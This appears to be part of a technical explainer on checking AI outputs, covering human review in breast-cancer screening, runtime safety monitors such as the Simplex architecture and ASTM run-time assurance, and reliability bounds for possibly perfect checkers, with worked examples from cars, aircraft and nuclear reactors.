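With these numbers, reviewers who look only at disagreements catch about as many errors as reviewers who check every map with the network's answer in view, but they look at less than 4% of the cases. Reviewers who judge each map before seeing the network's answer catch the most errors, but this saves no work.

In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall a woman for more tests but the AI flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it again with the AI's marks visible. The AI could therefore prompt another review without influencing the original decision, but this added to the readers' work.

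Hospitals can save work by replacing one of the two readers with AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output protects only their first judgement from its influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and reconsidered. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. A system avoids losing the first judgement this way if it keeps that judgement and sends disagreements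 to someone else.

**The human sees the AI's answer first.** Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms of 220 women that already carried marks from either an AI system or another radiologist. The final decision was right in 80.8% of cases when the AI had gone first and 85.0% when a radiologist had, mainly because this AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did and the second readers let many of them stand. When the AI's first answer and a radiologist's were equally right or wrong, the second readers did better with the AI's marks, mostly because they were more willing to reject its false alarms.

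Across all the readings, the first reader missed a cancer 52 times, and the second reader found it 20 of those times, a coverage of 38%. Radiologists reading alone had found 84% of the cancers. Cancers that one reader misses are probably harder than average to find, so only part of this gap can be due to seeing the first reader's answer.

**The human sees only disagreements.** *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with AI in the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. Pairs of radiologists or specialist radiographers then arbitrated, making the final decision on disagreements at one centre and on every proposed recall at the other. The final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. The AI cut the number of initial readings by 46%, but arbitrations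 rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other.

Arbitration removed many false alarms but also some correct ones. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings; afterwards, 9% remained flagged. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had reason to doubt it. In another 24, it had marked only the right place.

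Arbitrators also never see a cancer that both readers have missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported 40 cancers that two human readers detected but one human reader with AI missed, although the human reader with AI detected more cancers overall. The study estimated that using AI as the second reader would cut total reading time by 32%, assuming each arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

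These studies used different AI systems and compared them with different kinds of standard care, so their results cannot rank the three procedures. A trial that the NHS began in 2026 with nearly 700,000 women may compare the procedures more directly. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will test whether most images need one specialist instead of two. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026) reports that the AI will rate images before the specialists in one group and check them afterwards in another. However, dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that specialists will rate the images first in both AI groups.

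### When a person cannot be an effective check

A person can review a barrier map in the morning, but seldom has time to check outputs while a vehicle is moving. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to understand a scene and react, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 22.5 metres before braking begins. Less urgent work can also overwhelm a reviewer. If two programs send 600 disagreements a day to someone who can examine 400, the backlog grows by 200 a day until the reviewer starts to rush or the operator releases outputs unchecked.

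Some answers take too much work to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the model helped so little because checking a written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it. The trial did not test this explanation.

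A reviewer may also be needed too rarely to stay attentive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, and cancers that the AI has missed are rarer still. The problem is much worse in driving. If a vehicle meets a hundred obstacles a day and its network misses one in a thousand, a supervising driver would have to intervene every ten days. At one miss in a million, it would be about once in 27 years, so improving the network gives the driver less reason to watch and less practice at intervening. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had an operator on board to take over, but US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

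Skills may fade even in people who use them often. Sánchez reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, but nobody has yet shown that such audits make the combined system safer.

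## Checking in real time

A program may have time to correct a moving vehicle when a person seldom does. A real-time checker checks the output that the learned component has just produced from the actual scene, which a test before deployment cannot do, and it can stop a wrong output before it causes harm.

Besides judging correctly, the checker must respond before a deadline, have a safe fallback, and have the authority to intervene. If the lidar program in the example vehicle detected a missed pedestrian too late for the vehicle to stop, or if the planner overrode its command to brake, the vehicle would still hit the pedestrian.

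### The Simplex architecture

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace this kind of checking back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Simplex pairs a capable but not fully verifiable controller with a simple, verifiable one. In a car, a learned controller might steer and choose the speed, while the simple controller only brakes.

A decision rule chooses between the two controllers based on the set of states from which recovery is still possible. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a state consists of the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. A state is recoverable if the trusted controller has a safe action that leads to another recoverable state, so that it can keep the car safe from then on. If the brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, it needs v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per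 second. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a state is therefore recoverable if the obstacle is at least 33.3 metres away.

The rule has to switch controllers before the car reaches that limit. Suppose the checker runs every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.15 seconds to respond. Up to 0.25 seconds can then pass between one check and the moment when the next one takes effect, and in the worst case the learned controller accelerates throughout. If T is this delay, c the greatest acceleration and b the braking, the car needs a distance of at least

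vT + cT²/2 + (v + cT)²/(2b).

With c at 3 metres per second squared, the car could cover 5.1 metres and reach 20.75 metres per second, from which it needs another 35.9 metres to stop. The checker must therefore switch at 41 metres instead of 33.3. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The checker measures the speed and distance, and calculates the worst state the car could reach before the trusted controller could take effect.
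3. If that state is recoverable, the proposed action goes to the steering, motor and brakes.
4. If it is not, a switch disconnects the learned controller and connects the trusted one.
5. The trusted controller stays in charge until the car meets a separate condition for switching back.

The guarantee applies only if the car starts in a recoverable state and no sudden event puts it in an unrecoverable one. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot stop in time under either controller. The designer can reduce this risk only in advance, for example by making the car slow down beside parked vans.

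### Switching back

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard for unmanned aircraft, uses the same structure. It sets outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. Crossing the threshold activates the fallback. The fallback may then bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control, keep it safely between the threshold and the bounds, or fail to keep it within the bounds, which counts as a failure of the whole system.

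If the checker uses the same threshold to switch in both directions, control can alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which ASTM calls chattering. Suppose the trusted controller takes over 41.0 metres from the obstacle and brakes for a tenth of a second. The car is now 39.0 metres away, but it has slowed to 19.4 metres per second, which lowers the threshold to 38.8 metres. The checker therefore returns control to the learned controller, which still has not detected the obstacle and drives on. A tenth of a second later, the car is past the threshold again.

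A stricter condition for switching back prevents chattering. For example, the checker could return control only after the lidar has shown 60 metres of clear road for two seconds. Some designs never return control during a journey. This also avoids chattering, but a false alarm then takes control from the AI component for the rest of the journey.

Switching controllers can also do harm. If the learned controller is steering left and the trusted controller would steer straight, an instant change could jerk the wheel. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a switch that phases one controller out gradually. The switch is part of a system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the middle of a runway, using a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position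 from camera images.

Their system also has an intermediate fallback. In tests with a flight simulator, one network had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and a second network did better there but made large errors far out on the other side. When the active network does not meet its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other one can, and it switches to a conventional fallback only if neither can. This keeps the aircraft moving more often. But He and Schumann rely on the monitor's rules to treat the second network as safe, and those rules come partly from simulated runs, so the reliability of this step depends on how closely the simulator matches a real runway.

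### The time budget

The deadline for a real-time checker comes from the physical process it protects. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robots, points out that the surroundings keep changing while a robot senses and computes, so an answer can be out of date before the robot acts on it.

Suppose the lidar first detects a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking takes 33.3 metres, which leaves 16.7 metres, or 0.83 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the car starts braking.

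| Step | Time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar first detects the obstacle | 0 s | 0.83 s |
| Three more scans confirm it, at ten per second | 0.30 s | 0.53 s |
| The checker computes its decision | 0.20 s | 0.33 s |
| The brakes respond | 0.15 s | 0.18 s |

The three steps take 0.65 seconds, and the car stops 3.7 metres before the obstacle. With another 0.2 seconds of delay, the car would need 50.3 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at 2 metres per second. The result would be the same whether the delay came from a slow computation, a congested network or two more confirming scans.

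The times in such a budget have to be worst cases. A computation that takes 0.2 seconds on average but sometimes takes 0.5 seconds will sometimes miss the deadline, probably when the scene is crowded and the program has more objects to process. Trusted controllers are usually simple partly because engineers can calculate an upper limit on the running time of a short program without complicated branches.

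The calculation must also assume worst-case braking. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 66.7 metres. At that speed, even a checker that responded instantly could not prevent a collision with an obstacle first detected at 50 metres. With the same 0.65 seconds of delay, the highest safe speed on that road is about 15.5 metres per second (56 km/h).

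Driving more slowly is also the simplest way to gain time on a dry road. Slowing by 5%, from 20 to 19 metres per second, cuts the stopping distance to 30.1 metres and raises the time available for checking from 0.83 to 1.05 seconds, which allows two more confirming scans.

### Waiting for confirmation

Waiting for further scans to confirm an obstacle prevents a single bad reading from stopping the car. Spray from a lorry may appear in only one scan, whereas a parked car will appear in all of them. However, the car moves two metres closer to a real obstacle during each scan the checker waits for. The table uses the same figures as before and changes only the number of confirming scans.

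| Confirming scans | Total delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 s | Stops 7.7 m before the obstacle |
| 3 | 0.65 s | Stops 3.7 m before it |
| 5 | 0.85 s | Hits it at 2 m/s |
| 10 | 1.35 s | Hits it at 11 m/s |

Kaakai and Raffi explain why waiting is often acceptable in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (2023). In a well-designed system, no single wrong output leads directly to an accident. If a network misses an obstacle in one image and detects it in the next, the delay is a tenth of a second. The danger comes from persistent failures, which can coincide with other faults. Kaakai and Raffi therefore propose combining three checks: one on the present output, one on the recent past to confirm unusual behaviour over several cycles, and one that extrapolates trends into the near future.

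Only the check on current inputs had been tested. It flagged dark, bright or blurred images of welds on car parts so that a network would not assess welds from them. The check detected between 90% and 100% of the degraded images, depending on the type of fault, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. False alarms are a typical reason to add confirmation, although the test did not measure how many of them confirmation would have removed. Extrapolating a trend could let the checker act earlier, before a limit is reached, but it adds false alarms whenever the trend reverses by itself.

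Bloomfield and colleagues encountered both needless and late braking in the self-driving golf cart that they ran on rollers in a laboratory. Even when an object was at a fixed, safe distance, the cart sometimes registered it as too close and braked, apparently because the distance measurements from its stereo camera varied from one image to the next. After a single brake command, even a false alarm, the cart's software did not let it accelerate again until it had come to a complete stop.

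To reduce false alarms, the team proposed that the cart should react only after several brake commands in a row. But the lidar monitor for the camera's blind spot already stopped the cart later than it should have, judging by the lidar's own data, and waiting for confirmation would delay it further. If the false alarms come from the camera, the designers could require confirmation there and let the lidar monitor brake at once, though they would first have to find out why it was late. The team had not tested the proposed change. Shrinking the test distances to fit the laboratory had also made the camera's measurements less steady, so needless braking might be less common on a real road.

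A rule that requires consecutive detections can also take longer than it appears to. Suppose the lidar detects a real obstacle in 80% of scans, independently of the other scans. The chance of three detections in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%. In the time budget above, the checker has time for four confirming scans but not five. It gets three consecutive detections within four scans 61% of the time, so it would brake too late in 39% of cases. If it accepted any three detections out of four, it would brake too late in 18%.

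A designer can avoid part of this conflict by making the car respond in stages. Suppose the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, as soon as one scan confirms the obstacle, and brakes fully only after five. It then slows to 19.2 metres per second before full braking begins and stops 2.4 metres before the obstacle, whereas waiting for five scans without gentle braking led to a collision at 2 metres per second. If the alarm is false, the passengers will notice only a slight slowing. Staged braking does not help if full braking is the only safe response, or if even gentle braking is dangerous, as it might be on ice.

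### Letting the checker use learned outputs

Needless braking can also result from what the checker doesn't know. Bansal and colleagues started from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program checks a learned driving system and stops the car if the system has missed an obstacle. The program can guarantee detection of any obstacle of height y at distance x if

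y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the program would be certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high at 50 metres, but might miss a lower one until the car was closer. The guarantee therefore determines a maximum safe speed.

This program cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for objects in the next lane. The learned system estimates where the lanes are, but designers normally bar a checker from using such estimates, because an error in the learned system could then spread to the checker that is supposed to catch it. According to Bansal and colleagues, the safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft software prohibit a checker from using those estimates.

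Synergistic Simplex relaxes this rule. Bansal and colleagues draw the system as a graph in which an arrow leads from each function to every function that depends on it. Whether the checker may use a learned output depends on where that output lies in relation to the obstacle detector:

- **Independent:** neither function depends on the other. A lane detector may be independent of the obstacle detector, and the checker may then use its output.
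- **Upstream:** the obstacle detector depends on the function, as it would on a program that cleans up the camera images. The checker may not use it, because one fault could defeat both the detector and the checker.
- **Downstream:** the function depends on the obstacle detector, as a planner does. Bansal and colleagues exclude these outputs because using them would create a loop, which their analysis does not cover.

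They prove that, if the checker uses only independent outputs, it prevents a collision whenever the obstacle detector is the only part that fails. The proof also assumes that the graph has no loops and that all its paths end in one final command. For the car, they assume working sensors and stationary obstacles.

The lane estimates therefore have to be right. Bansal and colleagues compare this requirement to the usual assumption that the brakes work, and argue that a car with a faulty lane detector is in danger anyway because it may drift into oncoming traffic. This argument is reasonable for large errors, but an error too small or too brief to send the car off course could still make the checker assign an obstacle to the wrong lane.

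Their own formulas show what this can cost. Suppose both the lane detector and the obstacle detector have failed. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the checker. The chance of an unsafe action is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex, and
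- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no checker.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety when both detectors fail. Whether the added risk is marginal depends on the three values and on how often the detectors fail together, which they did not measure.

The two functions may well fail together, because "independent" has a third meaning here and means only that neither function uses the other's output. In the car that Bansal and colleagues tested, a single end-to-end driving model produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera images and lidar scans. If low sun makes part of an image unreadable, both outputs may be wrong.

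### What Synergistic Simplex gained

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, on roads without traffic. To imitate the learned system missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They put the obstacle either in the car's lane or close by in the next one, and ran each arrangement ten times.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
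|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, using the lane estimates raised the share of completed routes from 10% to 70%. The checker usually released the throttle instead of braking hard. It still stopped the car when the lane estimates showed the obstacle protruding slightly into the car's lane. Both checkers prevented every collision in the first arrangement, but the car stayed stopped and never finished the route.

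The gain is large, but it comes from one kind of scene, and the experiment assumed that the lane estimates were correct. It therefore did not measure the risk added by wrong lane estimates. Repeating the experiment with lane errors at a realistic rate would show how much of the safety benefit remains.

In Synergistic Simplex, when the checker rejects an action, it can also send the planner the constraint that the action violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and request another action. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out; otherwise the fallback takes over. The proof covers one action at a time, so the constraints must also require each action to leave the car in a recoverable state.

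A second attempt takes time, and the budget above left only 0.18 seconds, so a planner that needed 0.2 seconds to find a new path would be too late. Bansal and colleagues also found that timing mattered in a separate test with another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) despite a missed obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the checker would brake. They did not report how often the same planner succeeded without the checker's information, so the test does not show how much that information helped.

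### Guidance for aircraft

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on this kind of checker. ASTM, an international standards organization, calls the approach run-time assurance and describes four parts around the unverified function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which function controls the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions serve as fallbacks. Engineers must develop all four as rigorously as the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

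Several of ASTM's requirements address problems that the car example also has:

- The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.
- The fallback's output must be available at the moment of selection, so a controller that takes two seconds to start has to be running already.
- Exactly one function must control the output at any time, and only the monitor may choose it.
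- The system must detect and handle failures of its own parts, such as a monitor that has gone silent.

ASTM also requires designers to calculate the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. They may use the system only where the two sets overlap. Suppose the example car's lidar monitor works in clear weather and light rain but not in fog, and its braking controller works on dry and wet roads but not on ice. The car may then drive in light rain on a wet road, but not on an icy road, even in clear weather.

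ASTM allows some use of unverified data, but less than Synergistic Simplex does. The input manager may accept such data if it first checks that the values are possible and consistent with other measurements. For example, it would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees. A misplaced lane boundary is harder to reject because it may look just like a correct one.

ASTM lists the 2021 edition, which replaced one from 2017, as an active standard. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but considers parts of it applicable to aircraft with pilots. Following the standard does not certify an aircraft; the designer still has to turn the general architecture into requirements for a particular aircraft and show that the aircraft meets them. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to excuse a badly designed learned component.

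The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is still writing its rules. In a case study in its 2021 guidance, which He and Schumann used, an applicant first determines whether there is enough evidence about how the network was trained and how well people can understand it. If there isn't, the applicant must add a way to reduce the risk, such as a real-time checker with a fallback.

EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

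In June 2026, EASA released draft technical guidance on Level 3, or advanced automation, its term for systems that operate with limited or no human intervention in real time. Real-time checkers matter most at this level because there may be nobody on board to take over when the checker rejects an output.

### When the vehicle cannot stop

A car can usually brake to a stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying. ASTM calls this "fail functional", as opposed to "fail safe".

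The case is easier when the danger is brief and normal control can resume afterward. ASTM's example is the automatic system that keeps US Air Force F-16s from hitting the ground. The unverified function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When a collision is imminent, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control once the flight path is clear of the terrain.

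For a diving aircraft, the time budget can be expressed as height. Suppose an aircraft dives at 200 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees, and its autopilot can curve the flight path upwards with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The aircraft then follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40, or 1,000 metres, and loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or 134 metres, before it is level. It loses another 50 metres if the system takes half a second to react, so the system must act at least 184 metres above the ground. Taking another half second to confirm the danger would raise that to 234 metres. With a higher threshold, the system would interrupt more of the deliberate low flying it is meant to allow.

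Falling back safely is harder when an aircraft's learned component has failed permanently, because the fallback then has to fly the aircraft to a runway and land it. Braking a car from 20 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds, but if the nearest runway is 20 minutes away, the aircraft's fallback has to work for about 360 times as long. At the same failure rate per hour, it is about 360 times as likely to fail while in use. It also needs navigation, weather limits and enough fuel, which make it more complex and so harder to verify.

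The recoverable states also change during the flight. An aircraft with plenty of fuel can abandon an approach if the checker rejects the network's estimate of the runway's position. When little fuel is left, climbing away may be more dangerous than continuing, so the decision rule has to include fuel as well as position and speed. When there are several fallbacks, ASTM requires an order of priority, such as lowest risk first. A drone might return to its base if it can, land at a prepared site if it cannot, and open a parachute if neither is possible.

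A false alarm can also be dangerous in the air. Near Learmonth, the Airbus's stall protection had the authority to act quickly, and it caused the accident by acting on false data. In a car, the designer can often choose the cautious action when in doubt, but an aircraft close to the ground may not have one, because pulling up unnecessarily and failing to pull up can both be fatal.

A checker can reject a bad output, but it cannot supply a good one if only the learned component can do the job. Suppose a single-engine drone relies on a network to find a field to land in after its engine fails. A checker might detect that the network has chosen a lake, but the drone would still have no field to land in. The designer has to provide an alternative before take-off, for example by storing a list of surveyed landing sites and keeping the drone within gliding distance of one. From a height of 1,000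 metres, a drone that glides ten metres for every metre it descends can travel 10 kilometres in still air, and less against the wind. The trusted controller can then fly to a known site, but the drone must avoid routes where no such site is within reach.

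## How much protection a checker adds

A checker reduces a system's failures in proportion to its coverage:

system pfd = component pfd × (1 − coverage).

If the component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.001 and the checker catches 95% of its failures, the system's pfd is 0.00005. This coverage is hard to establish because the component seldom fails. The checker's own pfd cannot be used instead, because the same difficult demands can make both fail. If the checker is very simple, engineers can avoid this problem by estimating the probability that it contains any dangerous fault.

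### Checkers that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby call a checker "possibly perfect" if it is so simple, and has been analysed so thoroughly, that it might contain no faults that could cause a critical failure. A perfect checker has a pfd of exactly zero. It may still depart from its detailed requirements, for example by logging the wrong time, as long as it never fails in a way that matters for safety. Nobody can be certain that a checker is perfect, so the calculation uses the probability that it is not.

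A probability of imperfection of 0.01 means that if similar teams built a hundred checkers for the same task by the same methods, one would contain a dangerous fault and the other 99 would never fail, whereas a checker with a pfd of 0.01 fails on one demand in a hundred.

| | Checker perfect | Checker imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| **Component works** | System safe | System safe |
| **Component fails** | System safe | System may fail |

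The system can fail only if the component fails and the checker is imperfect. Let p be the component's pfd and q the probability that the checker is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

1. The checker is either perfect or imperfect before the demand occurs. For someone who already knows p, learning that the checker has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that the component fails on this demand. The two events are therefore independent, and both occur with probability p × q.
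2. An imperfect checker may catch some of the component's failures, but the proof assumes the worst case, in which it catches none.
3. The system's pfd is therefore at most p × q.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Unlike two probabilities of failure on demand, these probabilities can be multiplied, because only the component's failure depends on the demand. The second step already allows for the possibility that the checker's faults lie exactly where the component is weakest.

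The result is an average that no actual fleet would experience. Suppose 10,000 vehicles meet a million obstacles a day and their networks miss 1,000 of them. There is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and catches all 1,000, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and lets up to 1,000 past every day. The average of ten a day comes from combining these two cases.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) therefore warns against using the average pfd to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. A system with a constant pfd of 0.00001 has only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 demands. With this checker the chance is at least 99%, because there is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and so never fails.

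### The two systems at Sizewell B

The idea came from the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. One of the two authors took part in that assessment. Littlewood had already examined the case of a simple secondary system in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, and the later paper extends that work.

According to Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the government expected Sizewell B's software-based primary system to protect against all faults. The system also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. This makes it too complex for anyone to claim that the system itself has no faults, so its required probability of failure on demand (pfd) was no worse than 0.001. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until the utility had made an acceptable safety case. *Dynamic testing of the primary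 protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test programme that provided part of the evidence, using a representative set of the equipment.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that engineers might have been able to claim that the simple, hard-wired secondary system had no design faults. A regulator could have accepted high confidence in this claim, though not certainty. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown twice a year for 50 years. If the primary system has a 0.001 probability of failing on each demand, it has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in those 100 demands. If the secondary system has a 1% chance of containing a design fault, the chance that both ever fail together is at most 1% of 9.5%, or about one in a thousand. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Sizewell B's safety case.

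Newer designs still use this arrangement. Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor has a hard-wired system that backs up the main protection system and belongs to a higher safety class. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, sees strong potential in this backup. It also wants a stronger demonstration for the main system than is usual for that system's class, because the main system's reliability target is one failure in a thousand.

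### Doubts that go together

The proof treats p and q as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and one discovery can change both beliefs. If the component fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that the checker's developers misunderstood it too.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that everyone understood the requirements. In that case p is 0.0001 and q is 0.001; otherwise p is 0.0091 and q is 0.091. On average, p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, as before. But the average of their product is

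0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 × 0.091 = 0.000083,

more than eight times the 0.00001 that comes from multiplying the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from causes common to both channels, such as misunderstood requirements or shared equipment. They collect these causes in a single probability, C, and assume that the system always fails if one of them is present:

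system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

They suggest 0.00001 for C, which matches the lowest probability that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. They also consider values of q between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for suitable software. With p at 0.001, the results are:

| Probability that the checker is imperfect | p × q | With common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.000020 |
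| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.000010 |

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through the middle row. Making the checker a hundred times less likely to be imperfect only halves the limit on the system's pfd, because C soon dominates. At that point, engineers gain more by looking for shared causes than by analysing the checker further.

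### A perfect monitor of the wrong thing

Even a perfect checker protects only against the condition it monitors. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate that the designers of a monitor had considered impossible. The monitor worked as they intended, treating the readings as evidence of a faulty data link and triggering a reset.

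The opposite error occurred on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system rated healthier could no longer send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

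A condition such as "the roll rate is impossible" may indicate a fault reliably in normal flight but poorly in a stall. Because its accuracy varies from demand to demand, Littlewood and Rushby measure it as a reliability rather than including it in the probability of perfection.

False alarms need a separate calculation. A checker that rejected every output would count as perfect under the definition above, because it would never miss a failure. Littlewood and Rushby therefore also estimate the probability that the checker has a fault that causes false alarms. This may have to be much lower than the probability of a fault that causes missed failures, because a false alarm can do harm even when the component is working correctly. For an aircraft monitor, they consider a 0.001 probability of imperfection useful against missed failures. For false alarms, the probability might have to be 0.000001,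 unless a false alarm does little harm or testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise one.

### Multiplying claims and adding doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to use the bound without estimating how an assessor's doubts about the component and the checker are linked. The assessor makes a separate claim about each, then multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the two doubts. For example, someone who is 95% confident that p is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that q is below 0.01 can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 0.0000001. The product of p and q can exceed this limit only if at least one claim is wrong. In the worst case the two claims are never both wrong, so the 5% doubts add up to 10%.

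This result does not limit how bad the system might be in the remaining 10% of cases. To get a single probability that the system will fail on the next demand, an assessor has to average over those cases too, and that probability depends heavily on what else the assessor is willing to rule out.

| What the assessor believes | Limit on the average system pfd |
|---|---|
| The two 95% claims above | About 0.05 |
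| The two claims, and certainty that p is below 0.001 and q below 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| The two claims, and certainty that the average values of p and q are no higher than the claimed limits | 0.000002 |

The first limit is useless because a 5% doubt about both claims might mean a 5% chance that the system always fails. Ruling out such extreme cases makes the limit several thousand times smaller, so the evidence for ruling them out deserves as much scrutiny as the claims.

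Some assessors multiply deliberately pessimistic figures and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate that it does if the assessor adds one standard deviation to each average before multiplying. In the example of the misunderstood requirements, the standard deviations are 0.0027 for p and 0.027 for q. The product is then 0.0037 × 0.037, or about 0.00014, which is above the true average of 0.000083.

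This rule relies on the possibility that the checker is perfect, so it does not justify multiplying two pfds. Littlewood and Povyakalo developed a separate method for two channels that both have faults, where the assessor states a probability that the pair is "not worse than independence".

### Almost perfect checkers

Testing provides surprisingly little evidence of perfection. A checker that passes ten million tests may be perfect, or it may fail once in a billion demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore use a weaker property. They call a checker "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is no higher than a very small number, ε. If q is now the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect, then

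system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − q) + p × q.

The first term covers the few demands on which a quasi-perfect checker can still fail, on the assumption that the component also fails on all of them. If ε is one in a million, p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the limit is 0.000011, only slightly higher than before.

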